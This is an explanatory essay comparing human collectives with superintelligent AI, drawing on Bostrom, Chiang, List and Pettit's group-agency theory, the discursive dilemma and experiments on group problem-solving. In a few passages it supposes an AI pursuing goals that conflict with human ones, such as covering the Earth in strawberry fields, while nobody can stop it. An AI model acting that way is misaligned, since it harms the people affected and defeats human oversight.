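# Are human groups more intelligent, goal-seeking and agentic than individuals, and what does the comparison show about superintelligent AI?

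## What does it mean to say that human groups are already superintelligent?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds humans in virtually every domain of interest. The word is used mostly in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where many people worry that a superintelligent machine could pursue goals that conflict with human ones and that nobody could stop it. Several writers have replied that superintelligences already exist in the form of human groups, such as companies, states and whole cultures.

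In his essay *The other superintelligence*, Thomas DeWitt argues that human collectives are superintelligent because intelligence, goal-seeking behaviour and agency are all "present in greater quantities in groups of humans". He means this literally. On his account, a culture deals with an outside world of other cultures and nature, forms goals, and changes things in pursuit of them.

DeWitt cannot think of a reasonable definition of "intelligent agent" that would exclude a human collective. He also argues that countries share two features that make people fear an artificial superintelligence: people may not understand its goals and may be unable to stop it from harming them. No citizen knows a country's aims in full detail, and no individual can halt a country. He thinks this is true even of a charismatic leader, who has no political force without a following, which is itself a collective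 mind. Laws bind individuals in ways that they do not bind countries. Norms influence even more of people's behavior. For example, the American expectation that everyone be productive makes people feel guilty or even depressed when they are idle for long.

Neither argument establishes the claim about "greater quantities". If no good definition of an agent excludes groups, then groups are agents, but it does not follow that they are more agentic than a person. Nobody can stop a country, but that shows only that countries are powerful, and something can be powerful without being intelligent, as an avalanche is. DeWitt gives one sentence on intelligence itself, which says that countries are more intelligent than any individual because they consist of many individuals. That is an inference from size, and whether it holds depends on how the individuals combine.

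### Agency, goal-seeking, coherence and intelligence

An agent is a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and uses those representations to pursue its goals. Chess programs and foxes are both agents in a limited way. This definition does not require consciousness. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) similarly leaves open whether a superintelligence would have any experiences. A group agent is a group organised so that it has its own beliefs and goals and acts on them as a single agent. Philosophers have proposed conditions for group agency, which a collection of people does not automatically meet.

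Behaviour is goal-seeking when the outcome it tends to bring about best explains and predicts it, even when circumstances change. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom, but if someone slides a card across its path, it stops at the card. A hungry rat with a barrier between it and its food will try another way round. The usual outcome therefore helps to predict what the rat will do when its path is blocked, but not what the marble will do.

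Coherence is the degree to which an entity's behaviour fits one stable, consistent set of goals. If a firm's sales staff promise delivery dates that its factory managers have already ruled out, the firm is pursuing goals, but inconsistent ones. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems across many kinds of task, whatever that ability is used for.

Intelligence, goal-seeking and coherence can easily occur separately. A thermostat that holds a room at twenty degrees despite open windows and cold nights is goal-seeking and highly coherent, but it has almost no intelligence. A betting market may forecast elections better than most of the people who trade in it, yet it has no goal. A gifted person who changes plans every month has plenty of intelligence and little coherence. In his opening scene, DeWitt describes more than 6,500 people presenting work on measuring the Earth from space, with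 money from hundreds of independent organisations, and making uncertain progress towards "loosely related goals". The group is solving a great many problems, but it is much less clear that it has a single goal.

This difficulty becomes practical with companies, because the same conduct can point to a lack of ability or a lack of aim. A participant in an online discussion, *What is the relevance of profit per employee*, noted that firms get diminishing returns as they grow and often fail. Either firms try to maximise profit and are not very good at it, or they do not really have that aim, even though law, culture and their owners all push them towards it. Another participant answered that firms differ, and that only the enormously successful ones, with global reach and many thousands of employees, are candidates for superintelligence. That reply narrows the claim considerably, but does not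 settle whether other firms lack the ability or the aim.

Intelligence does not guarantee good judgment about which goals to pursue, either. Bostrom remarks, in a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*, that a society with greater collective intelligence is not necessarily better off, or even wiser, where wisdom means getting the important things approximately right. The statement "groups have more of all of it" therefore combines several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. For example, an experiment in which a committee solves puzzles faster than its members is evidence about its intelligence, but not about whether it has aims.

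### Which groups, and more than whom?

DeWitt switches between discussing organisations, governments, countries and cultures, which differ in how tightly their members are connected. A crowd, in the narrow sense needed for research on collective judgment, is a set of people whose separate judgments someone combines, as when a shopkeeper averages customers' guesses at the weight of a parcel. A team works together on one task. An organisation binds people through lasting roles and decision rules, so it can outlive every member. A society contains all of these, many of them in competition, and often has no procedure for making decisions as a whole.

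*Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021), a scholarly report, sets two conditions for calling a system collectively intelligent. Its components must have some agency, intelligence or ability to react to their surroundings, and the system's intelligence must depend centrally on their having it. A team that reaches an answer by arguing clearly meets both conditions. It is less clear that the parcel-guessers meet the second, because averaging works by cancelling random errors, and it would work just as well with a hundred imprecise scales.

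The phrase "more than an individual" also needs care, because a group can be compared with three baselines. The average-member baseline is the performance of the group's typical member, and the best-member baseline is the performance of its most able member. The separate-work baseline is what the same people would achieve working apart.

Suppose four friends enter a quiz of twenty questions. Answering alone, they would score 12, 10, 8 and 6, and at least one of them would get the right answer on 15 of the questions. When they confer, they sometimes follow the most confident person instead of the best-informed one, and they get 11 questions right as a team.

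| Baseline | Score to beat | The team's 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 9 | better by 2 |
| Best member | 12 | worse by 1 |
| The same four working apart, answers pooled | 15 | worse by 4 |

Someone arguing that groups are smarter than people can truthfully cite the top row, and a sceptic can truthfully cite either of the others. The gap of four in the bottom row is the process loss, the difference between what a group's members could achieve and what the group does achieve. The 15 is a demanding baseline because it assumes that the friends can tell whom to believe on each question. Where nobody can check the answers, a vote among the four separate sheets would be a fairer separate-work baseline, and it would probably be lower.

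The result can be reversed when the measure is volume of work. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of AI, gives the example in *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) that ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. Together they see far more patients than the average therapist or the best one, but no more than ten therapists in separate practices. A hospital is a better example of a group's advantage, because it can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person in it, and some treatments need several specialists at once. AI Impacts also reports, from what it calls a preliminary look at the evidence, that groups often beat individuals in head-to-head contests, but it specifies groups "of similar average intelligence" to the individuals. That compares the group with its average member, which is the easiest of the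 three baselines to beat.

DeWitt makes the much stronger claim that countries are more intelligent than any individual, including the most capable person alive. His reason is that a country has many people. That would be enough to show that a country can do more work than one person, but not that many people together do better on a problem that one exceptional person could solve alone.

### Speed, number and quality

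In 1998 Bostrom argued that organisations are not superintelligent. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect far cleverer than the ablest people in nearly all fields, including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. He allowed that it might consist of networked computers or even cultured brain tissue, so having many parts did not disqualify organisations. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than one human brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation, which nobody can have with the scientific community.

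The claim that companies are not intellects will not persuade DeWitt, since he disputes it. The point about breadth is harder for him to answer. A defender of groups can say that a company need never fall below human level, because it can always give a task to its best-qualified employee. But then the company performs only as well as that employee, which is well short of far exceeding humans.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and adding more of them or organising them better can improve it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, somewhat as humans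 can do things that other animals cannot, however long the animals try. In the guide's analogy, a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

Groups of people plainly belong in the collective category and share its strengths and weaknesses. A collective system does best on tasks that many people or machines can work on in parts at the same time. It has to spend time and effort on communication between its parts, and it can't finish an indivisible task as quickly as one fast mind could. The guide gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

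Organisations also tend to be slower than their own members. If someone steals chewing gum from a branch of Target, the American retail chain, an employee can step in at once, but that is one person reacting at human speed. The company as a whole had already spent months or years developing the procedures and incentives that put the employee there.

Bostrom nevertheless reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems that do not yet exist, which would have to vastly outperform every present-day collective and every other cognitive system across many very general domains. He ties this threshold to the early twenty-first century and grants that humanity today might look close to superintelligent by the standards of Pleistocene hunter-gatherers. Part of his disagreement with DeWitt is therefore about words. DeWitt compares groups with a single person, while Bostrom compares them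 with the groups that exist now, so no existing group can meet his definition, however much it outperforms a person. His definition therefore can't be used to determine how an existing state or company compares with one human being, which is what DeWitt wants to know.

AISafety.info, a website of introductory answers about AI risk, applies Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence to companies and finds them superintelligent "only in a limited sense". They come closest to the collective form. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such work divides into many human-sized pieces. Companies lack speed, since no number of programmers can write an operating system in one minute and no number of players can produce great chess at one second a move. They also lack quality. The site suggests that ten thousand average physicists would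 probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity.

The limits on speed are close to certain, because a company made of people cannot think any single thought faster than people do. The remark about Einstein is an intuition about an experiment nobody can run, so the word "probably" is warranted. A reader who commented on AISafety.info's answer objected to this point, arguing that the interaction of many human-level minds might emulate a greater mind, so a company's evolved structure could add something that the same minds working in parallel would lack. If so, the boundary between number and quality is less firm than the three-way division suggests.

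### Two opposite conclusions

DeWitt agrees that inventing artificial superintelligence would be a pivotal moment in history. He adds only that humans had already ceded much of their control to superior minds before AI. Others have taken the comparison further, in opposing directions.

One conclusion is that organisations are the real danger. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed News, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's scenario of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang says this AI behaves as every technology start-up would like to, pursuing growth single-mindedly, destroying its competitors and ignoring the side effects. He argues that the AI lacks insight, the capacity to step back and ask whether its course of action is a good idea, and that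 "we are already surrounded by machines" without it, namely corporations. He concedes that the people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but holds that capitalism does not reward them for using it.

He therefore worries about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and wants companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, though he does not call for abolishing it. He later made a broader point in an interview quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, saying that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply on the blog Slate Star Codex, disputes his history, denying that worries about AI risk originated in Silicon Valley.

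Chiang's comparison relies on different properties from DeWitt's. It requires companies to be goal-seeking, coherent to the point of monomania, and misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with those of the people they ought to serve. It doesn't require them to be cleverer than people.

The other conclusion is that people already live with such entities and have done fairly well, so they need not fear AI. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay on a website for writing about science and ideas, calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage, but also a great force for good that for the most part obeys the law. It predicts that computers will gradually take over the running of companies. It argues that the first superhuman machines will be expensive and use a lot of electricity, so they will have to make money by selling people things they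 want, under the rules that already govern business. Life would then be much like it is now, with cheaper goods and more leisure. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, has used a related idea about corporations to object to the case for AI catastrophe.

The Edge essay makes one large exception, for governments. They write their own laws and compete more through taxation, punishment and war than by making things, so its author thinks that having a superintelligence head a state could go very badly. DeWitt's main example of a superintelligent group is a country.

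## Can a group be an agent?

All of these arguments assume that a group can have goals. DeWitt could not think of a reasonable definition of an agent that would exclude a human collective, but one of the best-known definitions in philosophy excludes many collectives. The philosopher Christian List sets out three conditions in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which builds on *Group Agency*, his 2011 book with Philip Pettit. An agent must have beliefs about the world, goals, and the capacity to act on both, which matches the definition used so far.

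A group's organisation can play the role that a brain plays in an individual. Suppose a housing cooperative votes to accept a surveyor's finding that its roof will fail within two years. The cooperative's constitution commits it to keeping the building habitable, so it hires a roofer. The accepted finding serves as its belief, the commitment as its goal and the hiring as its action. Some residents may never have read the survey, and others may have voted against accepting the finding. List holds that even deep conflict among members does not count against a group's agency, as long as observers still need to treat the group as an agent to explain its behaviour.

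### Which groups qualify

List's examples of group agents are firms, courts with several judges, universities, churches, campaigning organisations and whole states. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, because treating them as one would explain nothing. He also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need. These people may share intentions and achieve a great deal together, but List thinks the agents are still the individual workers and villagers. Group agents usually rely on such cooperation, but cooperation is not enough to create one.

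DeWitt's countries and governments meet these conditions much more easily than his cultures do. A culture influences what its members do, but it usually has no procedure for reaching a judgment or adopting a plan. The 6,500 researchers in his opening scene also look more like List's villagers than like a firm.

Pettit distinguishes a group agent from a mere collection of people by whether it can commit itself. In *How to tell if a group is an agent* (2014), he argues that the group agents people recognise can all make contracts and commitments with others, as individuals can. Pettit (2023) identifies five elements of group agency: pursuing purposes flexibly, having members who acquiesce, authorising a voice, constructing that voice, and being able to make commitments. A group's voice is roughly a set of judgments that its members let stand as the group's and act on.

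Strikes show how the test works. If workers walk out spontaneously and their employer offers better terms, nobody can accept the offer for all of them. A trade union can, and the employer can hold the union to the agreement a year later, even if all its officials have changed.

### The discursive dilemma

A group needs some way of turning its members' judgments into judgments of its own. Majority voting, the obvious method, can fail even when every member reasons perfectly. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant breached it (Q).

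| | P: valid contract? | Q: breach? | P and Q: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each judge's own answers are consistent. If the court adopted them all, it would hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This happens because different majorities support the two premises. Judges 1 and 2 believe there was a contract, judges 1 and 3 believe there was a breach, and only judge 1 believes both. Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma.

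List and Pettit also give a more extreme case. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so the company will make the sacrifice if the votes on the conditions decide the matter.

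The problem can also build up over time. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority may well reject every answer that is consistent with the earlier votes.

A later review, *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009), gives the general condition. Majority voting can produce contradictions whenever the questions involve three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, though the rest could be if any one were dropped. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" are such a set. The problem cannot arise with a single yes-or-no question or several unconnected ones. The voting cycles that Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century are another instance of the problem.

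### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that majority voting is not the only procedure with this defect. They considered every possible procedure for turning members' judgments on P, Q and "P and Q" into a set of group judgments. They wanted the group's judgments to be complete, meaning that the group accepts either each proposition or its negation. The judgments also had to be consistent, so that the group never accepts both, and deductively closed, so that the group accepts whatever follows logically from its other judgments. They then set three conditions for the procedure itself:

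- Universal domain: it works for every combination of judgments that fully rational members could hold.
- Anonymity: it gives every member's judgments the same weight, so it makes no difference who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure can satisfy all of these requirements. The table above proves this for three judges. P has two supporters, Q has two, and the denial of "P and Q" has two. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters, and systematicity means that the same number must produce the same result each time. The court must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q", and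 it contradicts itself again. For any larger odd number of members, some pattern of votes leads to the same problem. For an even number, a tied vote on P is enough, because P and "not P" then have equal support and the group must accept both or reject both.

Giving up anonymity alone leaves only procedures that are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the judgments of one fixed member. Pauly and van Hees proved this in 2006, according to List's review.

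The most useful way around the problem is to give up systematicity. In a premise-based procedure, the members vote only on the premises, and the group derives the conclusion from the results. The court would find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree with that verdict. The procedure works as long as the premises are logically independent of each other and the members agree on which propositions are the premises. But one member of a promotions committee may want to settle a candidate's qualifications and experience first, while another finds it easier to judge whether the candidate deserves promotion and reasons backwards from there.

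A group can also avoid contradictions under majority voting if its members' views are similar enough in structure. List proved this for an odd number of members who can line up from left to right so that, on every proposition, all the supporters stand to one side of all the opponents. The group's judgments are then exactly those of the person in the middle.

Alternatively, a group can demand larger majorities. If it votes on k propositions, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the members to support each one guarantees consistency. The court has three propositions and three judges, so each proposition would need more than two thirds of the votes, which means all three. In the case above, the court would accept nothing and could not give a verdict. A group can also authorise someone to resolve contradictions as they arise, and List and Pettit suggest that company directors often have this role.

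### Does the group have a mind of its own?

List and Pettit draw the much larger conclusion from these results that a rational group agent's attitudes cannot simply mirror the majority views of its members, so the group has to develop "a mind of its own" (2011, quoted in Spiegel 2026, *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*). For example, under a premise-based procedure, the company with the safety guard judges that the sacrifice is worthwhile, although none of its owners does. Their opinions about the sacrifice itself play no part in the company's judgment.

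This inference does not follow from the theorem. The theorem shows that a contradiction is possible, but a group whose members line up in the way List describes could always follow its majority without reaching one. Such a group could still have beliefs and goals and act on them, which would satisfy all three conditions for agency.

A group can depart from its majority's views without having a mind of its own. A company run by a dictator may be consistent and routinely override its majority, but the only mind making its decisions is the dictator's. A premise-based procedure makes a stronger case for a group mind, because no single person's judgments determine the result. But the members' votes on the premises still determine it completely, and anyone who had the ballots could calculate it.

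It does follow, more modestly, that nobody can reliably work out a group's judgment on a question from its members' judgments on that question alone. To predict whether the company will buy the guard, an observer has to know how the company makes decisions and what it has already decided. This claim concerns prediction and explanation, and List and Pettit themselves call their arguments for the autonomy of groups epistemological. The claim is a good reason to say that a company has a view of its own. The argument also extends to goals because, as List notes, "accepting" a proposition in the mathematics can mean wanting it to be true.

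Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how such an agent could begin. On Pettit's account, individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how a group could undertake anything before it was an agent. A plausible answer is that each founder agrees as an individual to follow a constitution, much as List's villagers might agree to maintain a well, and the group begins to have judgments when the constitution comes into use.

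### Are group agents just coordinated individuals?

Irina Spiegel thinks that List and Pettit's arguments fail to show that group agents exist. She prefers an account based on the work of Michael Tomasello, a developmental psychologist who studies how human cooperation evolved. In Tomasello's theory, early humans had to hunt together or starve because their environment changed about two million years ago. They developed the ability to form a joint goal with a partner, and each partner knew both roles. About 150,000 years ago, as groups grew, people also became able to cooperate with strangers by relying on norms that everyone in their culture knew.

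Hunters pursuing an antelope together have a joint goal, unlike people who run to the same shelter in a storm. Spiegel argues that the hunters' goal exists only in the individual hunters, each of whom knows that the others share it. She takes Tomasello's "we" as shorthand for this. She thinks larger groups are more complicated cases of the same thing. In her view, some explicit or unspoken rule combines the members' individual intentions, and they go along with the result because they at least want to belong to the group.

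She therefore sees no need for a group mind in the discursive dilemma. If the members' judgments do not combine into a consistent whole, we can say they have failed to form a group view. They can also relax the conditions until they find a result that most of them accept.

List's main argument for the reality of group agents is that social scientists cannot make sense of how some organised groups behave without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as rational agents, and the "realist" school of international relations does the same with states. List adds that when scientists can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, they have a provisional reason to believe it has that property. Physicists have reasons of this kind for believing in gravity and electromagnetic fields.

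Spiegel replies that talk of group agents is merely practical. She compares it with thermodynamics, whose laws are much simpler than those of statistical mechanics but reduce to them entirely. Better research on individuals might likewise let us describe everything groups do without mentioning group agents.

I don't think this comparison helps her much, because things that reduce to something else can still be real. <br>

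Temperature reduces to the motion of particles, but hot water still burns people. If a company's decision to close a factory reduces in the same way to facts about people and rules, the company still made the decision, and the reduction explains what the decision consisted of. Spiegel also accepts that if the best scientific theories describe something, it exists, so her disagreement with List is largely about which theories are best. Tomasello's theory explains how people became able to cooperate, but it isn't meant to predict whether a particular airline will cut its fares.

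Her criticism is stronger against List's claim that social scientists must treat groups as agents. She complains that the 2011 book gives no example of a group whose behaviour is easier to describe without reference to the individuals in it. List's examples from economics and international relations partly fill this gap, but they show only that researchers find it useful to treat groups as agents, not that they have to. Evidence is also needed on how well real firms fit the economists' model.

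The two sides also disagree about blame. American regulators fined Facebook about five billion dollars for privacy violations, mainly over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Spiegel objects that such a fine may hurt employees and investors who knew nothing about the violations. List argues for holding the ferry company itself responsible for the 1987 sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law did not seem to hold any individual adequately responsible.

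Both cases matter for deciding whom to punish, but neither can show that groups are agents. List accepts the general point. A hurricane can cause enormous damage for which few people are to blame, but that does not make the hurricane responsible.

### Do groups have more agency, or only some?

Some groups, then, meet a reasonable set of conditions for agency. DeWitt claims that they have more of it than individuals, which requires agency to come in degrees. List allows that agents vary greatly in capacities and sophistication but offers no scale for ranking them, and the ranking depends on what one measures. A state can change far more in the world than a citizen can, but that is a difference in power. An adult human has emotions, hopes and fears, and can reason about right and wrong. An organisation can reason about right and wrong only if people have set it up to do so, for example with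 an ethics committee. A group agent can also act only if some of its members do, whereas a person can act alone.

List does suggest, in favour of groups, that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. His point is about coherence, and he offers no measurements to support it.

The discursive dilemma, however, shows that perfectly consistent people can form a group that contradicts itself. Adding more rational members therefore does not make a group rational unless it also has suitable rules. Individuals contradict themselves too, for other reasons, so the dilemma does not show whether people or groups are more consistent in practice. But it does mean that we can't infer how much agency a group has from its size.

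### Group agents and AI systems

In a 2021 paper, List argues that group agents and AI systems are both non-human entities that pursue goals and can greatly affect society. He even suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, with social instead of electronic hardware. This follows from functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system's parts do, whatever those parts are made of. If functionalism is right, brain tissue, computer chips or people following rules could all support an agent.

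List also finds that groups and AI systems both tend to combine information from several sources, have to revise their beliefs when new information arrives, and need to be rational as whole systems to function well. Both can also cause harm for which no human seems fully responsible. List therefore proposes that regulators should allow powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if those organisations have structures that make them fit to bear responsibility. He proposes a similar rule for autonomous AI systems, but would let their legal representatives take on the responsibility instead.

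The main difference is that a company is made of people, whereas people typically only design an AI system and put it into operation. Given a company's structure, what it thinks and does depends entirely on what its members think and do, so List needs the impossibility results to show that the company's views do not simply reduce to its members' views. He sees no need for such a proof with AI, because an AI system's beliefs and goals are not made up of anyone's attitudes. An AI system may also need little or no human input once it is running, so List thinks AI systems could become even more autonomous than group agents.

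The difference matters for what Pettit calls conversability, the capacity to respond when others challenge one's actions with moral reasons. A company may have this capacity only because its employees do. An AI system has no human members, so engineers would have to produce the capacity another way, such as by programming moral constraints or training the system on examples of moral decisions. List sees no barrier to this in principle, but in 2021 he did not claim that any existing AI system was truly conversable. People's success in reasoning with companies is therefore weak evidence that they could reason with an artificial agent.

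## When do groups solve problems better than their members?

Intelligence is easier to test than agency, because researchers can give the same problems to groups and to people working alone. Whether the group does better depends largely on how it combines its members' answers and on which of the three baselines it is compared with. Two simple models show what to expect.

### Majority voting

The first model is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each person votes correctly with probability p, and the votes are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is

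P(n) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k people vote correctly, and the sum covers every case in which those people form a majority.

If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The effect reverses when each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of three voters is right only 35.2% of the time, and the majority of 101 is almost always wrong.

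Condorcet's voters are all equally able, so the average voter is as good as the best. When voters differ in ability, the majority can be right less often than the best voter. Suppose one voter is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. Their majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is better than the average voter (70%) but worse than the best. It would take a majority vote of about forty independent voters, each right 60% of the time, to match the best voter.

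Shared errors reduce the gain from voting. Suppose that on half of all questions the voters repeat what they read in the same newspaper, which is right 60% of the time. On those questions, 101 voters are no more accurate than one. Their overall accuracy falls from 98% to 79%, and adding more voters cannot raise it above 80%.

Shared information can even make a large group worse than a small one. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) uses two simple models in which people can draw on several cues. Accuracy rose steadily with group size in only a minority of the environments, and in the rest a group of limited, often small, size did best. In a very large group, a cue that most people share decides almost every vote, whereas in a small group, people who noticed something else are sometimes the majority by chance.

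Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos reached a similar conclusion in a different way, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018). They point out that real committees rarely have more than 30 or 40 members, although people usually think large crowds are wise. Most questions an expert group faces are easy, but a few, such as an election with a surprising result, mislead most of its members. The table below applies Condorcet's formula to an invented case in which 60% of questions are easy (each voter is right 90% of the time) and 40% are misleading (each voter is right 40% of the time).

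| Voters | Right on easy questions | Right on misleading questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 97% | 35% | 72% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 25% | 70% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% | 61% |

Three voters get most of the possible gain on the easy questions. Adding more voters mainly makes the group more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions.

### When one member's answer is enough

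Voting is a poor way to solve an anagram. Once someone finds the word, everybody else can see that it is right, so the group fails only if all its members fail. If each of n people independently has a probability p of finding the answer, the group succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If five people each have a 30% chance of solving a problem independently, they will all fail with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%, so a group that needs only one of them to solve it will succeed 83% of the time. If the group needed at least three of them to solve it, it would succeed only 16% of the time.

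In this model, a group solves a problem only if at least one member would have solved it alone, and discussion only passes the answer on. The group can reach 83% when nobody in it gets more than 30% because different members solve different problems. But the same five people could do as well by working separately and comparing answers at the end. So where answers are easy to check, the formula gives the score to expect from separate work, and a group has to exceed that score to show that working together helped.

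The formula also assumes that the members don't all get stuck on the same problems. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of solving each problem in the same half of the set and no chance of solving the rest. Each person still solves 30% on average, but five people together now solve only 49%.

### Groups against their best members

Some groups beat their best member. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues asked people to work out a code, in which ten letters stood for ten numbers, in as few trials as possible. On each trial, the solvers proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was right. The researchers compared groups of each size from two to five with the best of the same number of people working alone.

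Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best individuals. They also proposed more complex equations, which can yield much more information. For example, the digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so adding all ten letters reveals which two stand for 4 and 5. Once one person suggests this, the others can check the reasoning and build on it. Laughlin, quoted in ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*, attributed the result to people's ability to work together to produce and adopt correct answers, reject wrong ones and process information effectively.

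*When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) found the same advantage with similar puzzles. Groups of three did better than pairs and better than even the best of the people who had worked alone. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on Letters-to-Numbers problems* (Laughlin, Bonner and Miner, 2002) had earlier reported the result given in its title.

At least on these puzzles, the advantage doesn't keep growing with group size. Laughlin's groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, and the researchers, quoted by the British Psychological Society, concluded that three people would be the more efficient choice. Counting trials also favours groups, because it leaves out how many people worked on each trial. Three people working separately can attempt three different codes while a group of three works on one, so a group that needs slightly fewer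 trials per code may still solve fewer codes per person.

Groups have more trouble when a correct answer is harder to recognise. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four and sets of four people working alone tried to infer a hidden rule from evidence. The groups matched the best of the four individuals at rejecting hypotheses that could not be right, but only the second-best at settling on the correct one. This is probably because several rules can fit the same evidence, so a member who has found the right rule can't immediately prove it to the others.

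A recent experiment on pairs shows how much this matters. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, tested 105 pairs of Australian students, most of whom had never met. The students answered questions alone and then agreed on answers with their partners. On every test, the pairs did better than their average member:

| Test | Average member alone | Pair |
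|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product that fits a customer's stated preferences | 58% | 74% |
| Arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 48% | 70% |
| Diagnosing patients from a memorised chart of symptoms | 55% | 86% |
| Completing visual patterns | 69% | 80% |
| Australian geography | 71% | 75% |

In one of the arithmetic puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents. If one partner says five cents, the other can check that the bat then costs $1.05 and the total is right. If every question were equally hard and the partners' errors were independent, the any-solver formula would predict a score of 73% for pairs on these puzzles, and they got 70%. On geography it would predict 92%, but they got only 75%. A student who knows that New South Wales has more people than Victoria can't prove it to a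 partner who disagrees.

On some of the tests, these scores overstate the effect of discussion, because the partners had already thought about the same questions alone. The table also compares each pair only with the average of its two members, so it does not show that the pair beat its better member.

### Process loss

The geography scores illustrate process loss, since the pair often had the information but failed to use it. Groups can also lose output because their members get in each other's way or put in less effort.

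Brainstorming is the best-known example. By 1987, experiments had repeatedly found that people think of fewer ideas in a group than the same number of people working alone, contrary to the claims of brainstorming's advocates. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, ran four experiments to find out why. They tested whether people contribute less when nobody can tell who contributed what. Participants did produce more ideas when told that the researchers would assess them individually, but groups still produced far fewer than people working alone. Fear of criticism did not explain most of the gap either.

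The last experiment tested a simpler explanation, that only one person in a group can talk at a time. Diehl and Stroebe put four people in separate rooms and gave them lights that showed when one of the others was speaking. People who had to wait for the others to stop produced roughly half as many ideas as people who could speak whenever they liked. This held even when they couldn't hear what the others said. Waiting therefore accounted for most of the loss, probably because people forget ideas or stop looking for new ones while they wait. The result concerns the number of ideas, so it doesn't show that groups are worse at choosing among them.

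Forecasting teams, by contrast, have done better than people working apart. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on a two-year contest in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of political and economic events. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone and others to work in teams, where they could share information and discuss their reasons. Working in a team made forecasts more accurate. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, and the journalist Dan Gardner, teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. Teams also beat a simple average of the crowd's forecasts by about 10%, a harder test because the average already cancels many individual errors.

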